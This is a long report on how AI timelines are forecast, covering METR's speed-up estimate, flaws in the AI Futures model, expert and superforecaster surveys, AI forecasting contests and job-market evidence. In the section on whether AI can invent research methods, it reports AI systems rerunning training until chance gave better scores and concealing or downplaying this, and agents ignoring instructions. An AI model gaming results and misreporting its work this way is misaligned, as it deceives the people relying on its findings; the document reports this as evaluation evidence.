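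The November forecast also rests heavily on a single source, METR's assessment, and Anthropic had redacted some of the key findings behind it. Filtering treats METR's central estimate as exact, although METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It also ignores the low probability the model had assigned to the result. Suppose someone believed the 4% figure, and thought that METR would report a speed-up this large 70% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After reading the assessment, that person should put the chance that it is real at only 0.028/(0.028 + 0.096), or 23%. The chance would exceed 50% only if the false alarm rate were below about 3% instead of 10%, which would be hard for any single investigation of such a messy question to achieve.

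The group accepted the measurement and concluded that its model had been wrong. This is defensible, since the 4% came from many guesses and Anthropic had been reporting speed-ups of 1.5 or more in its own documents. But it weakens the filtered forecast, because runs that happen to match one surprising number still come from a model that failed to predict it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason the model had failed but could not reach strong conclusions.

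METR's assessment is a good reason to move forecasts much earlier, but not to be very confident about a particular year. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028. His view seems to fit the evidence better than "likely in 2027", though the difference between them is small compared with how far both have moved from the forecasts of a year earlier.

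### Was it AI or extra experiments?

The sharpest criticism of the revision, made by Tadepalli (2026) in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up, but not faster growth in experiment compute. Using Ryan Greenblatt's model of research, he calculates that doubling a lab's experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. He thinks Anthropic has probably done something like this, because a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute.

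Doubling experiment compute would still leave most of the change unexplained. If progress has doubled and compute accounts for a factor of 1.24, other causes must supply a factor of 1.6. By an extension of Tadepalli's calculation, experiment compute would have to be roughly three times its trend level to explain as much of the acceleration as AI does. If the lab ran more experiments because AI had made them worth running, it is also unclear whether AI or compute should get the credit. The distinction matters for forecasting because a lab can move computing power from other uses into experiments only until those uses run out, so acceleration from this source would eventually fade.

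Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps researchers as much as some explanations of METR's result require. He calculates that if AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of them, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best models. OpenAI's researchers gave equivalent figures of 40% and 30%. He calculates that these imply AI speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%, although he expects the true figure to be higher. He adds that Google DeepMind has caught up on public benchmarks even though AI seems to have accelerated its research less than Anthropic's.

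A model fitted to Anthropic alone may therefore be a poor guide to the industry. METR's estimate could still be right, since OpenAI and Google may really have gained less.

Tadepalli's last objection is to the forecast of what follows a Superhuman AI Researcher. The group gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. But METR studied only AI research, and progress in law or medicine might require data that AI researchers can't generate themselves. The AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from research ability to general ability very rough, so the forecast for white-collar work deserves less confidence than the one for AI research.

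### Errors and omissions in the models

In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the timeline model behind AI 2027. One of his main complaints was that there was little evidence for the model's assumption that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. This assumption can determine the forecast by itself. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. The horizon then becomes infinite on the same date whether AI can initially do tasks that take a minute or a day.

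The group's argument that horizons must eventually become infinite is a fair reply, but it gives no reason to think that the curve has already begun to bend upward. The later move towards uplift partly avoids this problem, because a steady exponential trend is a more natural assumption for uplift.

Critics also questioned how the model filled in AI's contribution to research between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* discusses, among other things, whether the model's starting speed-up of 1.1 was measured against the AI of the day or against having no AI at all. The AI Futures Project later confirmed a bug in this part of the code. It also admitted the more basic mistake of assuming that software progress never gets harder, so that in the model, a permanent doubling of research productivity would permanently double the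 rate of progress.

The December 2025 model fixed both problems. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved back by about five years.

| Change from the AI 2027 model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less acceleration from AI before the milestone, including diminishing returns and the bug | About 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year |
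| Other changes, mostly to the time-horizon trend | About 1 year |

New evidence then moved the dates earlier again, by about a year and a half in spring 2026 and much further in November. The group's return to 2027 doesn't show that its original calculations were sound, because a model with serious errors can still give roughly the right date if the errors happen to cancel out.

Until August 2026 the model also left out the time needed to train new systems. A simulated lab's AI improved as soon as the lab discovered a better algorithm, whereas a real lab has to train a new model first. Suppose AI has made research ten times as fast, but training and testing a new model takes three months. The lab then does a year's worth of research in five weeks, but waits up to three months before the results improve the AI doing the research. Once Lifland and colleagues included this delay, very fast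 progress after full automation became less likely in the model.

They sensibly concluded that there may be other bottlenecks they haven't thought of, so they adjust the model's output by hand. In August Halstead lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum imposed on the step from an Automated Coder to AI better than top experts at almost everything. Nobody can check whether 25% and six months are the right numbers. But leaving the output alone would mean assuming that the model includes everything important, and the retraining error had just shown that it didn't.

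Other sceptics argue from economics. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The AI Futures Model already includes this effect through β. The disagreement is over how large the effect is compared with the improvement in AI's research taste. Historical data can't settle this because people did almost all the research until recently.

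### Can AI invent a research method?

Outsiders can test research taste, one of the model's central quantities, by giving AI systems a real research problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of AI chip time, without internet access, and asked them to invent a better way to improve a model after pretraining. Epoch AI could compare their inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method human researchers had recently published in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, because neither AI system had seen it.

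Sol's method noticeably slowed training. Allowing for that, it achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol not at all, so a lab using either for research would have to check its findings carefully.

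Newer models that had probably seen the published method during training still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several experiments with poor results. Fable 5 also didn't match the method when Epoch AI gave it the original paper. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out research as well as coming up with ideas.

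Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result with more open-ended questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took two research questions from unpublished conference submissions so that the agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers, but the original authors rejected both. Those authors were well placed to spot mistakes, but they may have judged the papers harshly because they had already answered the questions their own way. The agents' records showed that they ignored instructions and made recurring errors.

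These results are in some tension with the November forecast, because in its filtered simulations the typical AI of September 2026 already had the research taste of a median researcher at a leading lab. But the two studies are weaker evidence against this than they first appear. Epoch AI compared the models with a successful published method, and a median researcher given the same 3,000 hours might also have failed to find one. Epoch AI also tested only one innovation, using models older than the unreleased ones METR had considered. Halstead, meanwhile, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

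AI can speed up a lab without working alone. People at Anthropic told METR that most of the speed-up there came from AI assisting people, which could be true even if agents fail at whole projects. But a Superhuman AI Researcher has to work without human help, and these tests examine the step from assistant to independent researcher. In the AI Futures Model, that gap closes quickly as research taste improves. Two failed projects and one near miss by a model that knew the answer don't show how quickly it would close.

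*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable introduced new ideas in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had mostly made small adjustments, such as shortening the training schedule. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) plotted the history of seven long-running optimisation problems, including this contest and the NanoGPT speedrun. AI had contributed to the records in both, but neither trend had clearly steepened. METR did find clear acceleration in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities.

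Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, expects AI research to follow mathematics, where models could not add reliably in 2023 but have since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He argues that both fields reward enormous persistence in trying things that nobody has got round to. The main difference is the cost of testing an idea. A computer can check a proof cheaply and with certainty, while testing a training method costs thousands of dollars in computing time and gives a noisy result. That noise allowed Sol and Fable 5 to present lucky results as progress.

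Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat its test. The most useful version would include a lab's unreleased models and give human researchers the same problem and computing budget. Forecasters could then compare AI's research taste with a median researcher's instead of inferring it from the speed of a whole company.

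## Asking experts and trained forecasters

The AI Futures Model depends on settings chosen largely by judgement. A survey instead asks many people directly when something will happen. Respondents can consider anything they think relevant, including bottlenecks that nobody has put into a formula. But a small change in the question can shift their answers by decades.

### How a survey produces a date

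In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted took part, which is normal for a survey this large, and the team found no sign that this had biased the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the sample, but most of these experts were answering a question outside their usual work.

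Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve for each milestone. Half of the respondents gave the years by which the chance of arrival would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave the chance of arrival by set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Their headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

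An average curve can differ a good deal from the typical respondent's. If three people put the chance of arrival by 2035 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the average is 40% and the median is 20%, and neither figure shows that one person is nearly certain. The narrow band around the survey's average curve doesn't show this either. It represents uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks as more people reply, however much they disagree. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends shading the range that contains the middle half of individual curves.

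A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent someone who thinks a milestone may never arrive. For people who gave no probability beyond 50 years, the curve's shape determines the forecast attributed to them for the next century.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The survey's date is 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what was feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it. The questions are nearly the same, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close.

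Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because it also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have made full automation seem more distant. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't know which of these differences mattered.

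Asking for years or for probabilities also made a large difference, although the two forms should be equivalent.

| Method, 2023 survey | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, respondents named the years | 17 |
| Every task, both forms combined | 24 |
| Every task, respondents named the probabilities | 34 |
| Every occupation, both forms combined | 93 |

Respondents also estimated how far their own field had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. If progress continued at the same rate, reaching human level would take a median of 19 more years, which is close to the direct answers about tasks but far from the answer about occupations.

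With errors of this size, the forecast date is weak evidence. Changes between surveys are more informative, because the wording stayed much the same. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, then became 13 years earlier in the next survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that every group of forecasters it reviewed had moved its dates earlier in recent years, though it considered none of the groups especially reliable.

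### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to track whether individuals change their minds, which a one-off survey can't show, and to collect forecasts that can be scored much sooner than one for 2047. The institute has questioned largely the same people every month since June 2025 and plans to continue through 2028. Many of the questions can be settled within a few years. Panellists also write down their reasons.

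The panel began with 339 experts, of whom 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on policy. The institute added 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest qualified through strong results on a public forecasting site. Superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, but the questions they were forecasting were geopolitical.

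In the first three waves, the median expert expected AI's effect on society by 2040 to be comparable to that of electricity or the car, but experts disagreed widely. When asked how likely AI was to substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. The experts' professions explained almost none of the disagreement. Of 408 comparisons between professional groups, 7.8% were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance alone.

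Nine months later, the institute repeated its question about 2040, which uses a ten-level scale of technological importance with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of those who answered both times changed their rating by no more than one level. This small shift is believable because the institute asked the same people again, so a change in who replied could not have caused it.

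### When a vote share is not a probability

The panel's most widely quoted early result, that experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance, was a misreading of the answers. The figure also appeared in bin.ua's comparison with Amodei.

The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. No official statistic could show which one had come true, so the institute asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match in a December 2030 vote. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid one, and the institute presented this in its first report as the probability of rapid progress.

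The blogger titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that an expected share of votes doesn't reveal a probability. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone votes "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Another is certain that the panel will split, with 23% voting "rapid". Both give 23% as the expected share, but the first thinks a rapid majority has a 23% chance and the second thinks it has no chance.

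The institute accepted the criticism in November 2025 and corrected the report. Two smaller problems are harder to fix afterwards. Panellists could not reject all three scenarios, so the one they rated the best match may not have been a good match. A commenter, who had pointed out the error before titotal did, also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, which may have influenced how people saw the other two.

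### What the 2050 median means

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave the panel's dates for AGI. This time the institute asked directly for a probability, that before 2100 more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count, a commercially available system would have to meet two tests:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
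- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance. The widely quoted dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, are conditional on it happening before 2100. On the same condition, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

If we treat these medians as one person's forecast, the overall chance is 20% by 2039, 40% (0.8 × 50%) by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It therefore passes 50% in the late 2050s, several years after the headline date.

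Comparing these dates with forecasts for 2027 exaggerates the disagreement. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027. That milestone concerns AI research, and a lab could reach it long before anyone sold a system that beat top professionals in law, accounting and everything else. Their forecast also assumes no substantial slowdown, while the panel's answers allow for wars, regulation and anything else that might delay AI. Amodei's "almost everything" is closer to the panel's milestone, but he set no limit on cost or rule for deciding whether it had arrived.

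The dates of the forecasts also matter. The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. In another answer, the experts expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

The forecasts still disagree after allowing for all this. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate white-collar work would arrive before 2028, whereas the panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of its version of AGI by 2039. The panel also seems to have expected the measured trends to slow sharply. Its median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. Growing from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, which would be complete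 in early 2027 if each took four months and in autumn 2027 if each took seven. A forecaster could have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but anyone who relies on the median forecast is also relying on that expectation.

### Do people inside a lab know more?

Anthropic compared its staff's expectations with the public's in August 2026. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. When the survey company asked another 7,613 adults in September, the public figure was 44%, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

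The two groups answered under somewhat different conditions. According to Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the 10,980 adults came from an opt-in online panel, and their results were weighted to match the population. Adults could answer "don't know", and the analysis excluded the 12% to 21% who did so, depending on the question. The 1,334 staff had no such option, though they could skip questions. These differences could move the figures by several points but could hardly produce a gap of 52 points.

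| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI can already carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a professional | About 25% | About 25% |
| AI will be able to do so by 2027 | About 90% | 38% |
| Nobel-level discovery possible by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of own working hours that AI could do by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers only) |

The most interesting result is that the two groups agree about what AI can do today. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* argues that if privileged access explained the gap between their forecasts, they should disagree about the present too. This is a good argument against the simplest explanation, that staff have seen better models. It is weaker against the idea that staff have learned something about how fast models improve, because someone who has watched several generations of models might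 agree with an outsider about today's model and still expect much more of the next one.

Experience with AI seems to explain part of the gap. TecnoAndroid reports that 28% of Americans who had never used AI expected it to be able to do at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 56% of those who regularly used it at work and 96% of Anthropic staff. Type of job also matters, since many Americans do physical work. But regular AI users in technical occupations still expected AI to be able to do only 40% of their work, compared with 75% at Anthropic. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* adds that Anthropic staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try unreleased models.

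Self-selection could explain the rest. People who think AI will stall have little reason to join a company whose leaders forecast rapid progress. If selection were the only cause, people who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would have to be about 16 times as likely to end up at Anthropic as people who don't. (The odds of expecting one are 91 to 9 among staff and 39 to 61 among the public.) That is possible, but it seems more likely that selection and experience both contribute. Staff also have a financial interest in believing their company's product will be very valuable.

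Anthropic could separate these causes by surveying people when they accept a job and again a year later. Selection would be the main explanation if new employees already gave the same answers as established staff, and experience would be if their answers changed after they gained access to internal models. People who turned down an offer would be a useful comparison group because they resemble staff in most other ways.

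That test would show why staff believe what they do, but not whether they are right. Checking their accuracy would require scoring staff and outsiders on the same short-term questions, some of which depend on internal data. If staff did better only on the questions that depend on internal data, their advantage would come from better information rather than better judgement.

METR's investigation is the closest thing to such an experiment so far, because most of its team changed their minds after seeing Anthropic's records. This suggests that the internal data contain evidence for faster progress, but they may not support everything staff expect by 2030.

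Insiders can also forecast slower progress than outside forecasters do. In August the median staff member estimated that AI already did 51% of the work of building a frontier model, and expected 80% by the end of 2027 and 95% in 2030. A Superhuman AI Researcher that worked without people would presumably do more than 80%, so the staff forecast is slower than the one Lifland and colleagues made in November. However, staff gave their forecast before METR published its assessment.

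### AI systems as forecasters

Human panels are slow and expensive, while an AI system can answer thousands of questions in a day. The Forecasting Research Institute tests such systems on ForecastBench. Its dataset questions are about figures such as share prices and economic statistics, while its market questions come from public forecasting platforms and are more often about one-off events.

ForecastBench uses Brier scores, which for a yes-or-no question are the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no). A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The superforecasters last took part in 2024 and did not answer the same questions as today's AI systems, so the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty.

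In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. This result does not establish that they are equally accurate. On market questions alone, Cassi AI's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

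Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although teamwork and updating normally improve their accuracy. It added that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, need little political judgement. AI systems may also copy the crowd's forecasts. The forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

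The company has a commercial reason to doubt that software can replace its product, but most of these objections are sound, and the institute acknowledges the problem with the old baseline. A less convincing objection is that superforecasters beat both AI and the market on a US interest rate cut in September 2025. They were certain of the cut, while the market's odds were in the low 90s. A 92% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0064 when the event happens, so certainty barely improved their score on that question.

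A contest with current human forecasters answers several of the objections. In early 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting website, set ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI systems on 99 questions. It hid the professionals' answers from the AI systems and let the professionals discuss the questions with one another. It scored each yes-or-no question by a formula equivalent to:

score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

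The AI team averaged −1.25, which means it gave the outcome that occurred about 1% less probability than the professionals did. The interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could be better. In the second quarter of 2025, the average had been −20, or about 18% less probability. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Even so, the team result makes it believable that AI nearly matches professionals on short questions, without relying on ForecastBench's old baseline.

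According to a February 2026 report, the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that some superforecasters expected AI to beat the baseline early partly because of how the benchmark works. For example, they expected that with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually beat it by luck.

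### From short questions to AI progress

Every question in the Metaculus contest had an answer within months, and the habits that help on such questions may not suit long forecasts about AI. Metaculus advises its own AI forecasters to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for a three-month question, and 67% of the contest's yes-or-no questions resolved "no". Over several years of exponential growth, the same habit would make forecasts consistently too low.

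Short-term questions also do little to show which forecasters have the right growth rate. Suppose one forecaster thinks time horizons double every four months and another thinks they double every seven. Their predictions for next month differ by only 8%, far less than the error in METR's measurements, but their predictions for two years from now differ by a factor of six.

Human and AI forecasters can also draw on many past elections and interest rate decisions, but nobody has yet seen AI automate AI research. They have no reliable market price to copy for AI progress either, and some of the most relevant evidence is in lab records that neither superforecasters nor AI systems can read. A good record on short-term questions is still a reason to trust a forecaster's general calibration. For AI progress, the better test is a record on questions about AI that resolve at least a year or two after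 the forecast. LEAP is only beginning to provide such a record.

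## Forecasting effects on work and society

An AI system could outperform most accountants on every test without any accountant losing a job. To predict its effect on work, forecasters have to estimate its capabilities and also whether it is reliable and cheap enough to use, whether employers will adopt it, and how people and institutions will respond if they do.

### From capability to effect

Uncertainty multiplies along this chain. In the example below, a forecaster estimates how many office jobs AI will eliminate by 2030. The numbers are invented, and each high figure is only twice the low one.

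| Link in the chain | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of office work that AI can do | 30% | 60% |
| Share of that work for which AI is reliable and cheap enough | 40% | 80% |
| Share of that work for which employers adopt it | 30% | 60% |
| Share of the saved time that employers turn into job cuts | 25% | 50% |
| Office jobs lost (the four figures multiplied) | 0.9% | 14.4% |

The high result is 16 times the low one, but either would require all four estimates to be wrong in the same direction. If each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and an 80% range for the result is about 1.8% to 7.2%, a factor of four. The errors probably aren't independent, since a more capable system also tends to be more reliable and to spread faster, so a realistic range spans between a factor of four and a factor of 16.

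This calculation leaves out how customers respond, which can turn a loss of jobs into a gain. Suppose AI halves the labour needed for a medical scan, and hospitals order two and a half times as many scans because the price falls. Scanning then takes 25% more labour in total than before.

Benchmarks provide evidence about only the first link. AI companies' revenue, which some timeline models use as a predictor, shows that customers are paying but not what happens to their staff. Forecasters can learn more about reliability and adoption from records of how people use AI.

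### What usage data show

For the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from the Claude.ai app and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. All came from one week in November 2025. A Claude model matched each conversation or record to a task in O*NET, a US database of the tasks in every occupation. The Claude.ai sample covered more than 3,000 tasks, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations, and correcting errors in software alone made up 6%.

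Claude also assessed whether it had completed each task, and put its success rate at 67% on Claude.ai and 49% on the API. These rates may be too high because Claude was assessing its own work. Anthropic compared the assessments with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations, and says only that they are directionally accurate. The assessments also use only the conversation, so a report could count as a success even if someone later found a wrong figure in it.

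The simplest measure of a job's exposure to AI is task coverage, the share of its tasks that appear in the data. In January 2025, 36% of jobs had at least a quarter of their tasks in the data, and by the January 2026 edition the figure was 49%. The later figure pools data from every edition, so it can rise but not fall.

Coverage treats a task that fills the day and one that comes up twice a year as equal. Anthropic therefore also calculates effective coverage, the share of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully:

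effective coverage = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

- w is the share of working time that a task takes, which depends on how long it takes and how often it comes up.
- s is Claude's success rate on that task, or zero if the task doesn't appear in the data.

Claude covers only two of a data entry worker's nine tasks, a task coverage of 22%. But one of them, reading and entering data from documents, takes up most of the job. If it took 70% of the day and Claude succeeded 80% of the time, that task alone would give an effective coverage of 56%. For microbiologists, effective coverage is lower than task coverage, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes most of their time.

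In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) added a survey of about 9,700 users and compared three measures of exposure. Observed exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude, was lowest. Reported exposure, the share that users say AI could do entirely on its own, was higher. Theoretical exposure, the share a language model could do in principle, was highest. Forecasters who choose different measures will therefore disagree about the size of the effect even before they consider its timing.

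More than a third of the respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. People in highly exposed jobs expected about the same increase as people in less exposed ones. Anthropic suggests this similarity fits a broad improvement in AI's abilities. It could equally mean that respondents were applying one general belief about AI to their own jobs.

Claude's users also differ from the wider workforce. Only 12% of the respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. Anthropic could weight the answers to match the workforce's mix of occupations, but people who chose Claude and use it often would still differ from colleagues who use a rival product or none.

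Extrapolating the January data suggests that success on Claude.ai would fall to 50% only for tasks that take a person about 19 hours, whereas METR's figure for the same model was two hours. Claude.ai users avoid requests they expect to fail and correct Claude along the way, so the 19-hour figure describes people and AI working together on selected tasks.

Even a trend in one company's usage data can result from changes to its product. The share of Claude.ai conversations in which users hand over a task, instead of working through it with Claude, rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November. Anthropic had meanwhile added features such as file creation and memory, which may have encouraged collaboration.

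Usage data can't show how AI use affects work or employment. If a teacher asks Claude about a lecture, the record doesn't show whether the teacher then spends less time lecturing, let alone whether the school hires fewer teachers.

### Two older forecasts

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated, in *The Future of Employment*, that 47% of US workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70%. They and a group of machine learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then used those labels to train a statistical model that estimated the probability for 702 occupations from O*NET characteristics such as dexterity, originality and negotiation.

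Thirteen years later, the US has over 20 million more jobs. This doesn't refute the paper, because Frey and Osborne estimated only what would become technically possible, over an unspecified period of perhaps a decade or two. Readers who took the 47% as a forecast of job losses overlooked the other steps between technical feasibility and job loss. The figure also depended on the method. In a paper for the OECD, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) allowed for differences in the tasks that people with the same occupation do, and estimated 9% for the US.

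The ranking of jobs is easier to test, and it has held up poorly. Frey and Osborne gave writers and application software developers only about a 4% risk of automation, because such work requires creativity. Computing and mathematical tasks now make up a third of Claude.ai conversations, more than any other group. Being exposed to AI isn't the same as losing a job to it, but a forecaster who used the ranking to predict which jobs AI would reach first would have been wrong.

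Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years have now passed. US training programmes offered a record number of radiology places in 2025, and hospitals were struggling to fill radiologist vacancies.

Hinton later said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The January index partly supports him, since Claude does well at a radiologist's two most time-consuming tasks, interpreting images and writing reports. But the index is a poor measure of the whole job, which includes hands-on and administrative work that Claude can't do. Students who followed Hinton's advice would have stayed out of radiology during a decade of radiologist shortages. His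 advice also assumed that demand for scans would stay fixed and that hospitals would let software work alone.

### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites this as an example of the concerns that its study of US payroll records addresses. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* reports that in November 2025 Amodei expected significant effects within one to five years but said that their scale and timing were hard to predict. Because he said only that AI "could" eliminate these jobs, no outcome would prove the May prediction wrong, which is also true of his forecast about code.

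The US evidence now runs to June 2026. In their August revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread job losses across the economy. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% is the fall in the exposed group's employment relative to that of the less exposed group. According to Warszawa w Pigułce's *Sztuczna inteligencja nie musi powodować zwolnień*, employment in the exposed group fell by about 11% after November 2022, while employment in the less exposed group grew by about 10%. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19%. Most of this gap came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from layoffs.

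Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, describes the results as correlations, which don't establish that AI caused the gap. Critics blame interest rates, earlier over-hiring by technology companies, remote work or a market in which firms neither hire nor fire much, as Fortune (2026) reports. In the 2025 version of the study, the pattern remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely, and when they controlled for shocks that affected a whole firm. These checks make over-hiring and remote work less likely as full explanations, but they can't rule out that employers in a weak market cut junior office jobs first for reasons unrelated to AI.

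European studies have conflicting results. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports findings from the ifo Institute in Germany, the EU agency Eurofound and the European Commission.

| Source | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ifo, November 2026 | Germans aged 20 to 24 working full time in highly exposed occupations | Employment down 14% since the third quarter of 2022 |
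| Eurofound, September 2026 | People aged 15 to 29 in the EU | No confirmed disproportionate effect on the young |
| European Commission | People aged 20 to 29 in exposed EU sectors, 2022 to 2025 | Employment up 2.4%, compared with 6.2% for ages 30 to 54 |

The German figure is a simple fall in numbers, so the comparable US figure is 11%, not 19%. ifo's researchers acknowledge that part of the German fall may reflect a change in the number of young Germans or longer periods of training. Total employment in the most exposed German occupations nevertheless grew by 1.8%.

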